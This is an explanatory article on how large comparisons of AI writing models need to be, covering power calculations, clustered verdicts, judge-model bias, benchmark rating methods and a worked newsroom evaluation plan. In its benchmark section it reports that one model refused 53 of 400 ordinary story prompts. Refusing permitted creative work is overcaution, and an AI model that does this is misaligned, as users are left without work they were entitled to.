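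## How large must a comparison of two models be?

If the council repeated its test with different reports and different officers, the other model might win. Chance can affect a comparison of two writing models in at least four ways.

| Source of variation | How it could change the result | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Briefs | The set includes many subjects that one model handles well | More briefs |
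| Repeated runs | One model happens to write an unusually weak draft | Several drafts for each brief |
| Readers or judges | The readers, or the judge model, happen to like short sentences | More readers, or judge models from several developers |
| Order | Readers favour whichever text they see first | Put each model's text first equally often |

Two runs of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models, according to *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such calculations. How much repeated runs matter depends on the measure. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), they accounted for 11% of the variation in originality, compared with 41% for the choice of model and 36% for the type of prompt. They accounted for 34% of the variation in fluency, the number of ideas produced.

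Two variants of Claude 3.7 lead WritingBench's final table with 7.91 and 7.85. Both wrote for the same 1,000 briefs, so their scores can be compared brief by brief, which mostly cancels out the effect of a hard brief lowering both scores. If the differences between their scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, the standard error of the average difference is 1 / √1,000 = 0.032. This is roughly how far the average would typically move with a new set of briefs. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the 0.06-point lead, from about 0 to 0.12, so the lead could be noise. This calculation also assumes that the judge's scores are correct.

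Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this paired analysis whenever two models answer the same questions. If their scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that pairing can sometimes detect differences several times smaller than an unpaired comparison could.

### Detecting a 55% win rate

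Suppose readers would choose model A's text over model B's 55% of the time if they could compare endless pairs. Researchers usually plan for a 5% significance level and 80% power. At the 5% level, they would wrongly declare a winner in 5% of studies of two equal models. With 80% power, they would detect the true 55% in four studies out of five. The number of independent comparisons they need is

n = ((1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) / 0.05)² ≈ 780.

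The 0.05 at the end is the gap between win rates of 55% and 50%. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of comparisons needed. With 150 independent comparisons, researchers could reliably detect only win rates of about 61% or more.

Many studies of human preferences are too small. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) finds that many comparisons need substantially more votes to detect the differences at issue, even when they already have plenty. It recommends that researchers justify the size of a study with a pilot or a power calculation. Without one, a result is weak evidence, whether or not it shows a difference.

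The 780 comparisons must also be independent, and four verdicts on the same two texts aren't. If model A misunderstood the brief, all four readers will probably notice. For m verdicts per brief with a correlation of r between them,

total verdicts = independent comparisons × (1 + (m − 1) × r).

With four verdicts per brief and a correlation of 0.5, the multiplier is 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5, so the study needs about 1,960 verdicts on 490 briefs.

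Ignoring clusters of related questions can make results look far too precise. In Miller's example from DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the standard error was 0.44 points if the questions were treated as independent and 1.34 after accounting for the shared passages.

### Why more readers can't replace more briefs

The table shows how many briefs are needed to detect the same 55% win rate, still with a correlation of 0.5.

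| Verdicts per brief | Briefs | Total verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 780 | 780 |
| 2 | 590 | 1,170 |
| 4 | 490 | 1,960 |
| 10 | 430 | 4,310 |
| Unlimited | 390 | – |

Adding readers doesn't make up for having too few briefs. Ten readers can establish that model A wrote the better article about a tax reform, but not whether it would also write the better one about a hospital closure. Even with unlimited readers, a study with 100 briefs would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points.

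The right balance between more briefs and more verdicts per brief depends on how much readers agree. The lay readers in Chakrabarty and Dhillon's experiment agreed little, with a kappa between 0.07 and 0.22. If the correlation between verdicts on the same brief were only 0.1, a comparison with four verdicts per brief would need about 250 briefs, instead of the 780 needed with one verdict each. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) also recommends collecting more responses per item to reach a significant result efficiently. Its data include ratings of toxic text, on which people often disagree.

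A small group of readers also limits precision, however many briefs they read. Suppose the long-run share of briefs on which a reader prefers model A varies between readers with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. With four readers, the standard error of the estimated average share for readers in general can't fall below 5 points.

Repeated runs have a similar limit. In one of Miller's examples, a test with 198 questions can reliably detect a difference of 13.2 points with one answer per question and 7.5 points with ten. By the same formula, unlimited answers would lower this only to 6.6. According to LLM Stats' *Creative Writing v3*, EQ-Bench's creative-writing test uses 32 prompts and three runs of each. If wins on the same prompt correlate at 0.5, those 96 results are worth 48 independent ones, enough to detect a win rate of about 70%. (The judge's marks contain more information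 than wins and losses, so the actual test may be somewhat more sensitive.)

### When a model does the judging

Judge models make large samples easy to collect, but a larger sample doesn't correct for a judge's biases. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) used three judge models and five wordings of the instructions to score 4,676 pairs of answers from Arena's public data. It treated the average over all 15 combinations of judge and wording as the true value. With one judge and one wording, the usual 95% interval did reasonably well at 100 pairs. At 2,000 pairs it contained the true value only 78% of the time, because it had narrowed around the average for that judge and wording.

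On a safety benchmark, differences between judges accounted for 44% of the variance in the result. Using three judges and three wordings cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost of the simplest design. Running all the combinations eight times cost 120 times as much and reduced the error by only another 5%. The benchmark didn't involve long documents, so Messing's advice to run a small pilot is more useful here than the exact percentages.

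A leaderboard's error margins can also leave out sources of uncertainty. The published intervals for the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0 cover only the variation between repeated runs of the same 89 tasks, and they don't overlap for 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When Messing also allowed for the choice of tasks and of the software that runs the models, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

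### Ceiling effects and Lech Mazur's benchmark

A larger sample doesn't help if scores are already near the top of the scale. If a judge gives 9 out of 10 to nearly every competent story, a model's score will barely rise when its stories go from competent to excellent. This ceiling effect may be why the judge in Wan and Chen's study gave about 9 to novels with very different numbers of contradictions. Pairwise comparison can avoid the problem, because the judge has to choose between two stories even if it would have given both a 9.

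Lech Mazur's short-story benchmark originally scored stories from 0 to 10. Each story had to include ten assigned elements, such as a character, an object and a motivation. According to Epoch AI, each model in the original version wrote 500 stories of about 400 to 500 words, and seven judge models scored them on 16 questions.

In April 2026, Mazur archived the grades and made pairwise comparisons the benchmark's main measure. Mazur wants future public rankings to use comparisons, and keeps absolute grades only as a possible diagnostic. Mazur's stated case for comparisons is that both stories in each pair have the same required elements, so neither model benefits from an easier brief. A ceiling on the grades would also be a good reason for the change.

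The April ranking covers 23 models, none of them from the GPT-6 generation. These are the top six.

| Model | Rating | 95% interval | Chance of beating the other models | Bradley–Terry rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, highest reasoning | 4.04 | 3.79 to 4.35 | 92% | 6.11 |
| GPT-5.4, medium reasoning | 3.63 | 3.37 to 3.91 | 89% | 5.94 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3.34 | 3.17 to 3.47 | 87% | 6.06 |
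| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.15 | 2.69 to 3.61 | 85% | 5.85 |
| GPT-5.2, medium reasoning | 3.04 | 2.54 to 3.49 | 84% | 4.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.54 | 2.33 to 2.77 | 79% | 5.42 |

The intervals account for the choice of stories and judges, but not for refusals. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 53 of 400 prompts, and its rating is based only on the stories it completed. Someone who needed a story every time would probably rate it lower.

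Ratings based on comparisons are relative to the other models, so they wouldn't change if every model improved equally. Epoch AI points out that a model's rating can also change when other models join or leave the pool, even if its stories stay the same. Including some older stories in every round would help show whether models overall had improved.

### From wins to ratings

Mazur's main ratings use a method named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. It assumes that the quality of a model's stories varies around an average in a bell curve. The chance that A beats B is then

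P(A beats B) = Φ((R_A − R_B) / s),

where R_A and R_B are the ratings, s sets the scale, and Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. Mazur's version also uses the judges' margins, so a clear win counts for more than a narrow one. The last column of the table uses the Bradley–Terry model, Arena's method, and has a different scale. By that method, Claude Opus 4.7 is second and Claude Sonnet 4.6 beats GPT-5.2, so part of the order depends on the formula.

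Both methods can estimate results for two models that were never compared directly. Suppose A beats B in 60% of comparisons, and B beats C in 60%. On Arena's scale, each result gives a gap of 70 points. A is therefore about 140 points above C and should beat it 69% of the time. Mazur's ranking relies on such estimates because it compares only 134 of the 253 possible pairs of models directly. The estimate can be wrong if A and C differ in a way that didn't affect either model's comparison with B.

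The next table converts gaps on Arena's scale into win rates, and shows how many independent comparisons would reliably detect each one.

| Rating gap | Win rate | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51.4% | 9,500 |
| 20 | 52.9% | 2,400 |
| 35 | 55.0% | 780 |
| 50 | 57.1% | 380 |
| 100 | 64.0% | 98 |
| 200 | 76.0% | 27 |

A developer can produce a gap of this size by testing many versions and publishing only the best one. Messing cites evidence that 27 private variants of Llama 4 went through Arena before launch. The luckiest of 27 equally good variants would gain about 45 points with a median of 163 votes per model, and about 10 points with 3,464 votes each. If a single judge model with one set of instructions replaced the voters, the gain would still be about 41 points, because more data doesn't average out that judge's quirks.

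A single rating can also hide strong disagreement between groups. Suppose news editors choose model A over model B 80% of the time, and an equal number of features editors choose it 20% of the time. The two models get the same rating, although neither group thinks they are equally good. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection to rankings that reduce different needs to one score.

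### A complete evaluation for a newsroom

Suppose a newsroom wants to choose between two models for first drafts of 2,000-word background articles. A public ranking is only a starting point. In November 2026, Hong tested six models on Epoch AI's own work (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). None met Epoch AI's standard for employees, not even the two models at the top of its index.

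The newsroom can't evaluate 490 briefs, and a 55% win rate might not justify changing tools. It could plan to detect a win rate of 65%, which takes about 85 independent comparisons. With two verdicts per brief and a correlation of 0.5 between them, it would need 128 verdicts on 64 briefs. The evaluation could run as follows.

1. **Choose the briefs.** An editor takes 64 assignments from the newsroom's recent, unpublished work, with their source material. The mix of subjects matches what the newsroom expects to commission. Nobody changes the set after seeing a draft.
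2. **Match the lengths.** The editor tries both models on a few other briefs and adjusts the requested word count until their drafts average about 2,000 words. Mazur used a similar adjustment in an older version of the benchmark, which Ecosyste.ms' *LLM Creative Story-Writing Benchmark* reproduces. The newsroom also records how far each model missed the original target, since lengths can vary widely between runs.
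3. **Run each model twice.** Each model writes two drafts per brief in separate sessions, for a total of 256 drafts. One editor compares the first drafts and another compares the second.
4. **Hide the authors and swap the order.** A colleague removes the models' names and any standard opening or closing remarks. The model that comes first for one editor comes second for the other.
5. **Read everything.** Eight editors each read 16 pairs from beginning to end. They choose the better draft in each pair, without ties, and mark both from 1 to 10. A 6 means they would accept the draft from a freelancer.
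6. **Count errors separately.** A fact-checker who doesn't know the editors' verdicts checks the first drafts against the source material, and lists serious and minor errors and contradictions. A good mark for style can't cancel out a false quotation.

The newsroom should add 16 pairs in which the same model wrote both drafts, and give them to editors who haven't read those briefs. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a null test of this kind, in which no true difference exists. If editors chose the first draft in 13 of the 16, the newsroom would have reason to suspect order was affecting their verdicts. The marks in these pairs also show how much two drafts by one model normally differ.

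At 240 words a minute, reading two drafts takes about 17 minutes. Notes and marks might take another 8.

| Task | Amount | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing briefs | 64 × 15 minutes | 16 |
| Comparing the two models | 128 pairs × 25 minutes | 53 |
| Reading same-model pairs | 16 pairs × 25 minutes | 7 |
| Checking facts | 128 drafts × 30 minutes | 64 |
| **Total** | | **140** |

Each editor spends about seven and a half hours reading, preferably over several days. With 10,000-word drafts, the reading alone would take about 220 hours. The full study with 1,960 verdicts would take more than 800 hours even with 2,000-word drafts. *Qistas* (2026), a plan for evaluating short responses, allows for 25 judgements an hour. At that rate, 1,960 verdicts would take 78 hours, but editors would have less than two and a half minutes per verdict, which is too little time to read two full articles.

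### Reading the result

Suppose the newsroom gets these invented results.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons won | 82 | 46 |
| Mean mark | 7.4 | 7.0 |
| Mean of the 13 lowest marks | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Checked drafts with a serious error | 11 of 64 | 4 of 64 |

Model A won 64% of the comparisons. If the two verdicts on each brief correlate at 0.5, the 95% interval is 54% to 74%. The newsroom can also calculate an interval without assuming a correlation. A program draws 64 briefs at random from the set, allowing repeats, and recalculates the win rate using both verdicts on each brief drawn. It repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. This interval accounts for uncertainty from the choice of briefs but not from the choice of editors, which is reasonable if the eight editors are the people who will use the drafts.

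If the models had instead won 64 comparisons each, the interval would have been about 39% to 61%. This tie wouldn't show that they were equally good. Before the test, the newsroom should decide the largest difference it would ignore, and it shouldn't end the test early because one model is ahead.

Comparing the worst tenth of each model's drafts gives a different result from comparing mean marks. Model A usually writes the better article but sometimes produces one that an editor would have to abandon. Editors should reread those 13 drafts to find out whether their low marks share a cause, such as briefs with long interview transcripts. Refusals and unfinished drafts also belong in this group.

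Measuring rare failures takes a larger sample than measuring preferences. If a model produced no such failures in 128 independent drafts, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 2.3%. At that rate, a newsroom that commissions 20 drafts a week might see one about every two weeks. The newsroom could have both models write for hundreds more briefs and use a program to look for refusals, missing sections and wrong lengths. A person or a well-tested checker would still have to compare the drafts with their sources to find invented quotations.

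The difference in serious errors is less certain than the difference in preferences. Two equally accurate models would produce a split at least as uneven as 11 to 4 roughly one time in ten. The newsroom already has 128 second drafts that nobody has checked, and checking them would take another 64 hours. That seems worthwhile if editors plan to rely on the drafts without a full fact-check. If a fact-checker will check every article, the newsroom could reasonably choose model A now and set aside time to replace its occasional failures.
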